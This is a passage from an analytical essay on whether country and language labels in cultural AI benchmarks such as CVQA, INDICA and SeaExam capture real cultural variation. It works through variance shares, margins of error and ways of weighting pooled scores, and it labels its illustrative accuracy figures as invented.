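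The same problem arises within a single person when a migrant's child grows up with two cultures. A girl in Berlin whose parents came from Turkey might speak German at school and Turkish with her grandmother, with whom she makes manti, a kind of dumpling, at weekends. "Germany-German" fits her for questions about school and television, while "Turkey-Turkish" fits her better for questions about dumplings. But she may know nothing about Turkish exams or bus tickets. If an evaluator has to choose one label for her, it will be wrong about part of her life.

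Photographs of her manti would be just as hard to label. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested models on a dataset that labels each image's country by its GPS coordinates. A photograph of her manti taken in Berlin would be labelled "Germany". That label would be correct about the location, but a model that answered "Turkey" would be marked wrong despite having recognised the dish.

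### Language as something people do

Languages cross borders and move with families, so a language label might seem to avoid these problems. In *Language and Culture* (1998), the applied linguist Claire Kramsch describes three ways in which language and culture are bound together. People use language to express facts and attitudes that they share. They also create experience through it, since a message means something different in a letter than in a phone call, or in another tone of voice. And they treat their language as a sign of who they are. In this view, speaking is one of the practices that make up a culture, so a language is more than a label for a culture that exists apart from it.

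This view supports paying attention to language much more than it supports using language labels. A practice belongs to particular people in a particular setting, whereas the label "Spanish" covers hundreds of millions of speakers. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about setting with the word "bird", which suggests a robin or a sparrow in a test but a turkey at an American Thanksgiving dinner. A fluent English speaker from Lagos or Delhi could know the word and still not think of a turkey at that dinner. Zhou and colleagues add that language labels usually refer to the standard, most prestigious variety, which may not be what people speak at home.

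Language labels are probably most useful when answering an item requires knowing a local term, as with the item in CVQA's Javanese set about *polisi cepek*, or informal traffic controllers. They are less useful for an item about the colour of a city's buses, because residents would know the answer whatever language they spoke.

### Does a prompt's language change a model's perspective?

If a language carries a culture with it, a VLM might understand images from China better when users ask about them in Chinese. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It From My Perspective*, tested this idea. They measured Western bias as a ratio:

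bias = score on Western items / score on East Asian items

A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and a ratio of 2 means the model does twice as well on the Western items. Ananthram and colleagues tested models on three tasks: naming everyday objects, answering questions about images from CVQA and an older benchmark called A-OKVQA, and choosing the emotion that a work of art evokes. Culture mainly meant where the photograph was taken in the first two tasks, but it meant the annotators' language in the art task, since most of the artists were Western. The researchers call this use of country and language as proxies a simplification that risks reinforcing stereotypes.

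The study first asked existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, each question in English and in Chinese. More than 90% of the models showed a Western bias on each task. Chinese prompts reduced this bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

These models differed in too many ways for the researchers to identify the cause, so they trained six of their own. They started from two language models of the same size, Llama2 and Baichuan2, each trained on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Llama2's text was mostly English, while Baichuan2's was a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The researchers connected both to the same image component and trained them on matching captions and instructions in English, in Chinese or in both. In the art task, the models trained on captions in the prompt's own language showed the following Western bias.

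| Artworks | Language model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Llama2 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| All | Baichuan2 | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Positive emotion in one language, negative in the other | Llama2 | 3.45 | 2.47 |
| Positive emotion in one language, negative in the other | Baichuan2 | 2.71 | 1.23 |

Chinese prompts reduced the bias in every comparison, but much more for Baichuan2. Question answering followed the same pattern. On the narrower set of English- and Chinese-speaking countries, Chinese prompts reduced Baichuan2's bias from 1.45 to 1.17 and made little difference to Llama2's. Prompting in a language seems to help mainly when the model has learned a lot from text in that language. Llama2 could write fluent Chinese, but the researchers could decode only English words from its internal states.

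The question-answering ratios are hard to interpret on their own. In the narrower comparison, the Western questions came from A-OKVQA and the Chinese ones from CVQA, so part of the 1.45 ratio may be due to CVQA being harder. The drop to 1.17 is better evidence because the images and questions stayed the same, but a ratio can also fall because a model gets worse on the Western questions.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the prompt's language, at least when the task is to recognise places. Kadiyala and colleagues showed models such as Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories and asked where each came from. They wrote the prompts in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. Changing the language shifted average accuracy by less than 2%, which they describe as partly contradicting Ananthram and colleagues. But the two studies used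 different tasks, and the prompt's language may matter more when a model judges which emotion a painting suggests than when it recognises a building.

The results for individual countries are more useful for judging language labels. Spanish prompts improved accuracy for Spain but made almost no difference for Latin America. If Spanish worked as a cue for one shared culture, it should have helped with Mexico as well as Spain. Portuguese prompts improved the results for Brazil but worsened those for Portugal, possibly because they made the models guess "Brazil" more often.

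### When every country has only one language

Many evaluators pair countries with languages, which can make it impossible to tell whether the country or the language explains a low score. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a text benchmark with ten country-language pairs, including India-Hindi, Türkiye-Turkish and United States-English. Its cultural part tests whether a model notices a local sensitivity inside an ordinary request. One Turkish scenario includes a plan to throw away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful. Two native-speaking annotators per country chose the final scenarios.

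Ten leading models from 2025 and early 2026 noticed the problem in 69.5% of the American scenarios on average, but in only 38.5% of the Turkish and 37.7% of the Indian ones. The gap of about 32 points between the United States and India could mean that the models know less about Indian customs or that they work less well in Hindi. In simplified form, the score for a pair is

s = a + c + l

where a is a baseline, c is the effect of the country and l is the effect of the language. When Hindi appears only with India and India only with Hindi, the evaluator can estimate c + l but neither of them separately. She would need several countries that share a language, or several languages within one country. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing Spain, Mexico and Argentina in future work. CVQA already has both arrangements, although differences in the difficulty of its questions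 get in the way.

Choi and colleagues tried English prompts for seven of the countries. The average was 47.5% in both English and the local languages, but the results differed by country. Local languages did better for Spain, France and Germany, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, while English did better for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers suggest that this is because much of the detailed writing about non-European societies is in English, but they treat the pattern as tentative because they tested only seven countries and the effects are small.

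Switching the prompts for India to English raised scores by at most 4.2 points, so the language of the prompt can't account for most of the gap with the United States. The models' general skill in a language doesn't explain the scores well either. On a test of general knowledge in all ten languages, the models did worst in Korean, yet South Korea had the second-highest score for cultural sensitivity. India's gap with the United States could still have several other causes, including harder Indian scenarios and a shortage of Hindi text about Indian customs.

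### The case for country labels

People in one country live under the same national laws, and many of them follow a similar curriculum, watch the same broadcasters and have the same days off. Governments often created these institutions to make their citizens more alike. If they succeeded even partly, the political origin of nations is a reason to expect country labels to work as stand-ins for culture.

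*Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* (Obradovich, Özak and colleagues, 2022) offers some of the best evidence for using country as a stand-in for culture. The researchers collected data on nearly 60,000 interests that Facebook attributes to its users, from religion to video games, and calculated the share of people in each place who had each interest. They counted two places as culturally close if these shares were similar. All but two of the European regions they studied were closest to another region of their own country. Paris, for instance, was more like the rest of France than like Madrid. The exceptions were Flanders in Belgium and Donegal in Ireland. The researchers link both to border changes over the past two centuries.

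This supports the premises that people under one country label are alike and that people under different labels differ. But the data cover only Facebook users and depend on which interests the company chose to track. European borders also often coincide with language boundaries, so some of the similarity between French regions may be due to their shared language. Within India, the groups of regions that Obradovich and colleagues found roughly matched the country's language families, which supports CVQA's decision to subdivide India by language.

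*Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings from Google's Quick, Draw! game. Players had 20 seconds to draw something such as a fish, a phone or a pizza, and their internet addresses showed which of 236 countries and territories they were in. A computer grouped similar drawings of each thing, separating pizza slices from whole pies, for example.

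The researchers then used an odds ratio to measure how much each country favoured each version. If 600 of a country's 1,000 pizzas were slices, compared with 400 of every 1,000 elsewhere, its odds ratio for slices would be (600/400) ÷ (400/600) = 2.25. The researchers treated countries with similar odds ratios across many subjects as close to each other. The strongest links formed recognisable regions, such as South America and the post-Soviet countries. The network also resembled one they built from the World Values Survey, a standard source for cultural distances between countries. On average, this resemblance was 45% stronger than the survey network's resemblance to one built from word meanings.

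The 45% advantage is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers gave every country a single main language in the network of words, so Australia and the United States had exactly the same distance from Italy. Almost any measure that separated the two countries would have had a built-in advantage. The 45% figure also fell to 17% when the researchers kept only the 50 countries with the most drawings, and to 3% with the top 25.

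Even so, the study is good evidence that visual habits differ between countries in ways that match differences in values. People in many countries draw both slices and whole pies, and the countries differ mostly in how common each is. A player's country therefore helps predict her drawing but doesn't determine it. Because the drawings and survey answers are both averaged by country, their agreement shows little about how alike people within a country are.

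Country labels are also practical, because population figures, surveys and maps already come by country and an evaluator can usually check where a photograph was taken. Kadiyala and colleagues could cover 211 countries and territories because the labels were available, and they defend the labels as a practical proxy for coarse cultural signals. When models had to name the country without a list of options, their average accuracy was 49% for South Asia but about 12% for Central Africa and 11% for Central America. A developer can conclude from gaps like these that a model needs more pictures of Cameroon or Honduras, even without a theory of culture.

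### What the defence covers

Country labels are most defensible when a question is about something the state creates for the whole country, such as banknotes, licence plates, public holidays or school exams. A wrong answer about a Mexican banknote is a mistake about Mexico, no matter who uses the note.

These labels are also suitable for finding large differences in how well models recognise places, and for adapting a product to a national market, which is known as localization. Zhou and colleagues argue that much of the research on culture and language models is better understood as localization than as an attempt to make models culturally competent. A company that launches an assistant in Japan needs it to get Japanese addresses, manners and holidays right, so "Japan" is a sensible label. AlKhamissi and colleagues, despite their criticism, would keep the nation as one layer among several,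 partly because regulators need it. A national regulator is responsible for everyone in her country, so a score for the country is relevant even if the people in it have little else in common.

A language label is the right one for testing whether a model can read a question and answer it in that language. It can also support a claim about knowledge that is part of the language, such as proverbs or forms of address, if the evaluator specifies which variety was tested.

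The defence is much weaker for claims about minorities, people with ties to several places, or one person's tastes and beliefs. It also doesn't automatically extend to labels that merge several countries into a region, because people in neighbouring countries may not share the laws and schools that made the national label plausible. Even for a single country, claiming that a model serves "Indian culture" well requires evidence that people across India share the knowledge the questions test.

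## How much people differ within a country

Whether people across India share the knowledge that a question tests depends on how much they differ and along which lines. Lived cultural variation means the differences in practice, knowledge and meaning among people who share a label, and in one person across situations and time. CVQA's India-Marathi label, for example, covers more than 80 million speakers, most of them in the state of Maharashtra. They differ in many ways:

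- Region: Families on the coast eat a lot of fish and rice, while flatbread made from sorghum is a staple inland.
- Religion and caste: Each autumn, Buddhists gather in Nagpur to mark the day in 1956 when B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion of Dalits, whom other castes had treated as untouchable. Many of their Hindu neighbours celebrate Dussehra on the same day.
- Class: A banker in Mumbai and the woman who cleans her flat may both speak Marathi, but they probably have very different kitchens and weddings.
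- Generation: Some grandmothers know songs that women sang while grinding grain by hand, which their grandchildren have never heard.
- Town and country: A farmer may decorate his bullocks for the festival of Pola, which a child in a tower block knows only from clay toys.

One person's customs also vary by setting and over time. A woman might touch her grandmother's feet at home and shake hands at the office, and she might give up a weekly fast after twenty years.

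Some of these differences matter more to a benchmark than others. A Buddhist in Nagpur would probably recognise a photograph of a Hindu festival that she doesn't celebrate, so a question about its name might be fair to her. A question about what "people" do on that day would be harder to defend, because not everyone who knows about a practice takes part in it. Even people who share a practice may disagree about what it means.

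### Dividing variation into two parts

Social scientists measure how much of the variation in a population follows a border by splitting its variance. Variance is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For any set of groups,

total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

Between-group variance is the variance that would remain if everyone had their group's average score. Within-group variance is the average variance inside the groups. Dividing the between-group variance by the total variance gives the share of variation that lies between groups.

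Suppose people in two countries with equal populations answer a survey question about respect for authority. The mean answers are 4 and 6, and the standard deviation is 2 in each country. The overall mean is 5, and each country's mean is 1 point away from it, so the between-country variance is 1² = 1. The within-country variance is 2² = 4, so the total variance is 5, and only 20% of it lies between the countries.

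Even with a gap of two points, the two populations overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve in each country, the difference between a random person from the higher-scoring country and one from the lower-scoring country has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(4 + 4), or about 2.83. The person from the lower-scoring country therefore scores higher about 24% of the time. An employer who assumed that every newcomer from the higher-scoring country was more deferential than every newcomer from the other would be wrong about that often.

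The same calculation works for other shares, still with two countries of equal size and equal spread.

| Share of variance between the countries | Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Chance that a person from the lower country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.46 | 37% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.2% |

Yes-or-no differences between groups also tend to account for a small share of the total variance. In the earlier example of pizza drawings, 60% of one country's players drew a slice, compared with 40% elsewhere. With equal numbers of players in both groups, the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the between-group share is 4%. The other 96% is within the groups, even though most people would call a 20-point difference in a habit noticeable.

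A variance share depends on the question asked and the countries surveyed. Adding a third country with a mean of 12 would raise the between-country share even if every answer in the first two stayed the same.

### What surveys of values have found

Much of the evidence comes from research in the tradition of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he used surveys of employees' values to score countries on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept inequality in power), individualism, masculinity (whether competition and success prevail over care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance. His tables gave researchers convenient country scores, and many of them used nationality as a measure of a person's culture.

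In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's dimensions or compatible ones. They found that about 80% of the variation in values was within countries. They concluded that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies than of the cultures of countries.

Each data point in this analysis is the average of a group surveyed in an earlier study, such as students at one university or managers at one firm. The 80% therefore describes how much such groups, rather than individual people, differ within a country, and the 24% from the worked example can't be applied to it. Part of the variation may also come from differences between the studies, which used different questionnaires in different decades, although Taras and colleagues rescaled the scores to reduce this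 problem. They also had to merge countries with little data, and counted the Arab countries, for instance, as one. Differences between Egypt and Morocco therefore count as differences within a single country, which inflates the 80%.

Country explains even less of the variation among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a 2005 re-analysis of Hofstede's own data by Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang, who found that country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in individuals' answers to the survey questions. Hofstede had put the share at 4.2%. At that share, a random person from the lower-scoring of two countries would outscore a random person from the higher-scoring country about 38% of the time. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* concludes from the re-analysis that workplaces in one country have plenty of room to develop different cultures.

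But answers to a single survey question are noisy. People misread the question, tick a box in a hurry or would answer differently next week, and all of that counts as variation within the country. So 4.2% is probably too low an estimate of how much a country shapes lasting values.

Taras made a bolder claim about income in the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016). He said he could predict a person's values fairly accurately from her earnings but would probably get them wrong from her nationality. The article gives the example of Chinese and American lawyers, who may be trained to expect a clash over individualism but are probably quite alike because their circumstances are similar. This is plausible, but group averages can't show what any one lawyer values. Inferring a person's values from the average for her income group repeats the mistake of inferring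 them from a national average.

Dividing a country into ethnic groups would miss much of its cultural variation. In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) analyzed survey data on norms, values and attitudes from 76 countries and found much larger differences within ethnic groups than between them. Ethnic identity still predicted people's answers, which is possible because a large survey can reliably detect a small average difference. Ethnic diversity was also a poor guide to cultural diversity. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association describes Egypt as having many ethnicities but a fairly homogeneous culture, and Germany as having little ethnic diversity but a variety of cultures.

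For a benchmark such as CVQA, this means that using six labels for India instead of one is still likely to leave most of the variation in attitudes within the labels. Taras and colleagues argue that dividing a country into smaller regions makes each region more uniform but also produces many regions that resemble one another. They add that values may differ between the mailroom and the executive suite of the same building, a difference that geographic labels would miss.

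All of these studies concern values and attitudes, whereas most VQA items concern dishes, clothes, buildings and festivals. Taras and colleagues acknowledge that country may be the best proxy for language, customs and artefacts. Neighbours who disagree about obedience to parents may still call a dish by the same name.

### Why regions can still cluster by country

However, Minkov and Hofstede reported in 2012 that regions of the same country tend to cluster together in their values. Obradovich and colleagues found the same pattern in the interests of Facebook users in Europe.

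This is compatible with a small between-country share, because averaging over a region removes most of the differences among its people. If a researcher divides each of the two countries with means of 4 and 6 into ten regions that differ only by chance, and surveys 100 people in each region, the standard deviation of a regional average is 2/√100 = 0.2. Nearly all the regional averages will therefore fall between 3.6 and 4.4 in one country and between 5.6 and 6.4 in the other, forming two separate clusters. About 96% of the variance among regional averages lies between the countries (1/1.04), compared with 20% of the variance among individuals in the same population.

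Combining many questions similarly makes it easier to guess an individual's country. On the single question about authority, 31% of people in the lower country score above the midpoint of 5, so a researcher who relied on that answer would guess their country wrong. Averaging 25 such questions would reduce her errors to fewer than 1% of people if answers were unrelated within each country. Real answers are related, so she would need more questions. But even a correct guess about someone's country would help little in predicting their answer to the next question, since 80% of the variance in answers is within countries.

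Taras and colleagues also used averages but found little variation between countries, probably because of the kinds of groups they compared. Samples of managers and students from one country differ in age, income and education, whereas two regions each contain a mix of people, so these differences largely cancel out. National clusters among regions are therefore good evidence that countries differ on average, but not that people inside a country are alike. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model serves individual users also needs to know how much people within a country differ.

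### Five regions of India

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether people across a country share the same everyday knowledge. It introduces INDICA, a text-only benchmark covering eight subjects, from food and festivals to finance and traffic, taken from a standard anthropological catalogue of cultural topics. The researchers wrote sample questions, had GPT-4 generate more in the same style, and edited the results down to 611 questions, such as "What is the most common gift given to new parents?"

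They then recruited 25 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with five each from North, South, East, West and Central India. All of them had spent more than half their lives in their region, and each answered all 611 questions in their own words, for a total of 15,275 answers. A region had a consensus on a question if at least four of its five participants gave equivalent answers. GPT-4o first labelled answers as equivalent or not, and two of the researchers checked every case. The benchmark includes the 515 questions on which at least one region had a consensus.

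All five regions had an internal consensus on 132 questions, and on 52 of these (39.4%) they all gave the same answer. The abstract says that only 39.4% of questions elicited agreement across the regions, which is easy to misread as a share of all 515 questions. The 52 are about 10% of that total. The 39.4% measures how often regions agree when each has an internal consensus, while the 10% also counts the many questions on which people within some region disagreed. An appendix table gives 49 of 106 questions for what seems to be the same check, without explaining the difference.

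Participants from the same region disagreed very often. West India had the most consensus, but its participants agreed on only 354 of the 611 original questions, and those in East India agreed on 276. Across the five regions, about 47% of the possible regional answers are missing because participants didn't agree. Regional labels would therefore still miss a lot of variation within each region, although some of it may come from open-ended questions with several good answers.

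Pairs of regions agreed more often than all five regions did together, which is a much stricter test because one dissenting region is enough to fail it. Where both regions in a pair had a consensus, their answers matched 68.3% of the time for North and Central India, the most similar pair, and 60.1% for South and East India, the least similar. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural commonsense in India is "predominantly regional, not national", but any two regions agreed more often than not.

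The rule for a match was also strict. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about festive fabrics. The answer for the gift to new parents was jewellery in North India, bangles in South India, jewellery and sweets in Central India, and clothes in the other two regions. Since bangles are jewellery, a more lenient judge might have found fewer regional differences. Other contrasts are hard to dispute. For harvest festival games, participants from the South named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a bull, while those from Central India named kite flying.

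Agreement varied a great deal by subject. The percentages below are shares of all the questions kept in each subject, so they should be compared with 10.1%, not 39.4%.

| Subject | Questions kept | All five regions agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
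| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |
| All subjects | 515 | 52 | 10.1% |

Participants from different regions agreed most about traffic, as one would expect if national rules make people's knowledge more alike. In every region, for example, participants said that tinted car windows were not allowed. They agreed least about food and festivals, which are common subjects in image benchmarks. More than a fifth of the questions were about festivals, so a benchmark with fewer of these questions would have shown more agreement between India's regions.

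#### Which India the models know

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the question named a region, the models gave fully correct answers only 13.4% to 20.9% of the time. Most of their other answers were partly correct, largely because the scoring counted any answer with extra information as only partly correct, even if the information was true. In a check of 100 partly correct answers from Claude, 89 contained extra information. The models did about equally well on every region, so this test alone gives little evidence of unfairness between regions.

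A second test left out the region and asked the models to choose the most appropriate answer for India. It used 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers. The researchers ran each question 30 times with the options in random order, and compared how often a model chose each region's answer with how often random choice would.

| Region | Average share of choices | Compared with random choice |
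|---|---|---|
| Central | 26.9% | 1.37 times |
| North | 23.7% | 1.21 times |
| South | 18.5% | 0.88 times |
| East | 15.2% | 0.82 times |
| West | 15.0% | 0.73 times |

All eight models favoured Central and North India. The abstract gives the excess as 30% to 40%, which fits the average for Central India but not the 21% for the North. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that Hindi, the main language of both regions, dominates Indian text on the web, and that Hindi films spread the same customs. They didn't test these explanations, and the Hindi film industry is based in Mumbai, in the region the models chose least.

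Random choice is also a debatable standard of fairness because it gives each region the same weight whatever its population. A model built to be right for as many Indians as possible would lean towards the more populous regions. The significance tests also treat every run as a separate observation, but repeating 79 questions 30 times doesn't provide 2,370 independent pieces of evidence. The tilt is still a useful warning, because if a benchmark had one label for India and took its answers from Delhi, these models might look better than they would to someone in Kolkata.

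#### What five people can show

Five participants per region are enough to show that Indians differ, but too few to measure how common a practice is in a region. Suppose that 80% of people in a region would give a certain answer. The chance that at least four of five random participants give it is about 74%, so INDICA would miss this majority about a quarter of the time. If the same 80% majority existed in all five regions, all five samples would show it only about 22% of the time. Many customs widespread across India could therefore be absent from the 132 questions by chance.

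A small sample can also show a consensus that doesn't exist. If a region's people were evenly split between two answers, five participants would still produce a "consensus" on one of them 37.5% of the time. Two regions with the same even split could then appear to have opposite customs.

The five also don't represent everyone in their region. South India alone includes Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, with several major languages. Prolific probably attracted people who speak English and spend time online, and Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine religion, caste, gender, or differences between urban and rural areas. INDICA is good evidence against assuming that all Indians share one set of everyday practices, but it doesn't show that five is the right number of regions.

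### Disagreement about one's own country

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), another text-only study, measured disagreement in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its 200 participants made 4,098 judgements about 63 everyday situations. Each situation set a local custom against a personal preference, such as accepting a host's coffee or declining it to avoid caffeine late in the day. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

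The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular of the two options, so 50% is the lowest possible value.

| Where the situation took place | Would follow the custom themselves | Considered the custom appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

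People agreed least about their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to psychological research which found that people see more variety in their own group than in others. A simpler explanation may be that the survey told participants the local custom, and someone who knows nothing else about Afghanistan has little reason not to follow it. High agreement about a foreign country may therefore reflect shared unfamiliarity. A panel of outside annotators could look consistent for the same reason.

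The same people sometimes answered the two questions very differently. In one group of Brazilians, only 20% said they would have accepted the coffee, but 80% thought accepting it was appropriate. A benchmark item that treats accepting coffee as the Brazilian custom would describe the norm correctly but not what most of this group would do. Another problem for scoring is whether to count a majority answer as the truth.

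Borah and colleagues also tested which factors best explained whether people followed the custom. They fitted a statistical model, removed one factor at a time and recorded how much worse the fit became. For people's own choices, removing the country of the situation worsened the fit by 67.4 units, and removing the participant's country worsened it by 18.5. For judgments of what was appropriate, the figures were 53.5 and 22.9. Age and gender had no significant effect. Country therefore mattered most, even though people from the same country disagreed. Two countries can have different average answers while their individual answers overlap.

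This result supports country labels somewhat, but less than it first seems to. Where the situation took place had the largest effect, but that effect could partly reflect the customs chosen for each country. Removing age and gender changed the fit by exactly 0.00, which is odd because even an irrelevant factor usually improves a fit slightly. Another term in the model may have carried the same information. Borah and colleagues also left out class, religion, ethnicity and caste, so their study can't show that country matters more than these.

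### Income in household photographs

Photographs provide evidence about one dimension of lived variation, income. The Dollar Street collection shows household objects and activities and records each home's monthly income. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used the collection's 38,479 images from 63 countries. The monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices.

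The photographs show how much an everyday activity can vary. Under the topic "bed", a French home with an income of $14,573 has a Western bed. A home in Nepal with an income of $172 has a charpai, a light bed with a woven surface, and one in Malawi with an income of $39 has a straw mat. For cleaning teeth, the pictures include a toothbrush in Spain, a chewing stick in Nepal and fingers in India.

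Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to measure how closely each photograph matched the name of its topic, such as "stove" or "couch", and the scores generally rose with household income. CLIP dates from 2021, but the researchers also found an income gap in SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

Some of the gap may come from the labels rather than from the model's ability to recognize objects. A low match between a straw mat and the word "bed" is arguably correct. The researchers estimate that the original topic and the object in the picture didn't match in about 38% of cases. When they described objects by function instead, for example as something that provides a place to sleep, the gap shrank.

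These results don't show how much of the gap lies within countries. The income groups combine homes from all over the world, and the poorest groups contain more homes from poor countries. A low score for them could be due to income, country or both, just as the effects of country and language can't be separated when every country has only one language. To separate income from country, an evaluator would compare richer and poorer homes in the same country. India would be a good place to start because the collection has 4,704 photographs from there, and the household incomes include $49 and $1,050 a month. This comparison isn't possible with CVQA, which doesn't record the income of the household or annotator behind a photograph.

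## What happens when several categories are pooled into one

Evaluators often pool cultural labels, merging several into one group before computing a result, even though people who share a single label already differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues, for example, merged CVQA's six Indian country-language pairs into a single group for India.

Evaluators usually pool categories because each label has too few questions for a reliable score. Pooling also removes some labelling problems. If a sweet is labelled India-Marathi but Telugu speakers make it too, the choice between the Marathi and Telugu labels stops mattering once both belong to "India". A table with 39 rows for every model is also hard to read, so many readers would look for an average anyway.

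### More questions and a smaller margin

When a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an evaluator drew many question sets of the same size from the same large supply, about 95% of a model's scores would fall within the margin of error around its true accuracy. For a model with 60% accuracy, 100 questions give a margin of about ±9.6 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues scored models on half of CVQA, and that half includes 662 questions from the six Indian country-language pairs. Pooling these questions reduces the margin to about ±3.7 points.

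The wider margin is a particular problem when evaluators compare the highest and lowest of many scores. Chance helps determine which labels get those scores, and evaluators could easily mistake the resulting gap for unfairness. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% on every label, and each label has 100 questions. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 12 points with six labels and about 19 points with 25.

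Even these margins are probably too small for CVQA. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula, which assumes many independent questions, because benchmarks are often small and their questions related. CVQA has about two questions per image, and a model that misreads an image may well get both wrong. If correctness on two such questions had a correlation of 0.3, the margins would grow from 9.6 to 10.9 points for 100 questions and from 3.7 to 4.3 for the Indian pool.

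### The gap inside an average

The harm from pooling depends on how different the pooled categories are. The accuracies below are invented, but the question counts come from Zhao and colleagues' evaluation half.

| Pair | Questions | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| India-Bengali | 143 | 70% |
| India-Hindi | 101 | 70% |
| India-Marathi | 101 | 70% |
| India-Tamil | 107 | 60% |
| India-Telugu | 100 | 50% |
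| India-Urdu | 110 | 40% |
| All six pooled | 662 | 60.4% |

Pooling makes the score more precise, but it hides a 30-point gap between Urdu and the three best-served pairs. The separate scores are enough to detect this gap. With about 100 questions each, the difference between Hindi and Urdu has a margin of error of about ±13 points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference of 30 points.

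A pooled score can rise even when the score for the worst-served group falls. If a new version of the model gained 5 points on Bengali, Hindi and Marathi but lost 12 on Urdu, the pooled score would rise by 0.6 points while the gap grew from 30 to 47.

Zhao and colleagues' table of accuracies has a single line for India, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 62.4% on the evaluation half. Readers can't tell from that figure which of the six pairs the model handles worst. The table also has one line for all the Spanish-speaking countries, which would hide any gap like the one between Spain and Uruguay in LLaVA-1.5's scores.

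### Three ways to weight the members

A pooled score is a weighted average of its members' scores:

s(pool) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where the weights add up to 1

Merging all the questions weights each label by its number of questions. An evaluator could instead weight the labels equally or by the number of people they represent. India's 2011 census counted about 528 million people with Hindi as their mother tongue, 97 million with Bengali, 83 million with Marathi, 81 million with Telugu, 69 million with Tamil and 51 million with Urdu. With the invented accuracies above, the three methods give the following results.

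| Weighting | Weight of Hindi | Weight of Urdu | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By questions | 15.3% | 16.6% | 60.4% |
| By label | 16.7% | 16.7% | 60.0% |
| By population | 58.1% | 5.6% | 65.8% |

Weighting by questions is the hardest to defend, because the weights depend on how many questions each team of annotators wrote. Weighting by population suits a question such as how well the model serves a typical speaker of these languages, but small groups barely affect the score. If the model's accuracy on Urdu fell from 40% to zero, the population-weighted score would drop by only about 2 points. Equal weights protect small groups better, although they depend on how finely someone divided the labels.

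SeaExam, a text-only benchmark of school exam questions from Southeast Asia, shows how much the weights can matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise it for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, but the benchmark's own paper, *SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't support this. It describes questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, with a separate score for each language and no set for Singapore or Malaysia. The only pooling in its main results is an average of the three languages.

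Liu and colleagues tested nine models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the two lowest averages were almost equal. The last column below shows what the average would be if every question had the same weight, based on their question counts.

| Model | Indonesian | Thai | Vietnamese | Average by language | Average by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 41.6% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 39.9% | 39.1% |
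| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.1% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 39.3% |

Aya has the higher average if each language counts equally, but Mistral does if each question counts equally, because the Thai set is the largest and Aya is weak in Thai. Both leads are too small to be meaningful. The models differ much more in how widely their scores vary across languages, with a gap of 18.2 points between Aya's best and worst languages and only 7.4 between Mistral's. Aya's Thai score is also not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone choosing a model for users in Bangkok would learn almost nothing from the averages.

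### When pooling reverses a comparison

Pooling categories can change which of two groups seems better served. A model can perform better for one group in every category, yet worse for that group when the categories are combined. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen when the groups have different mixes of easy and hard categories.

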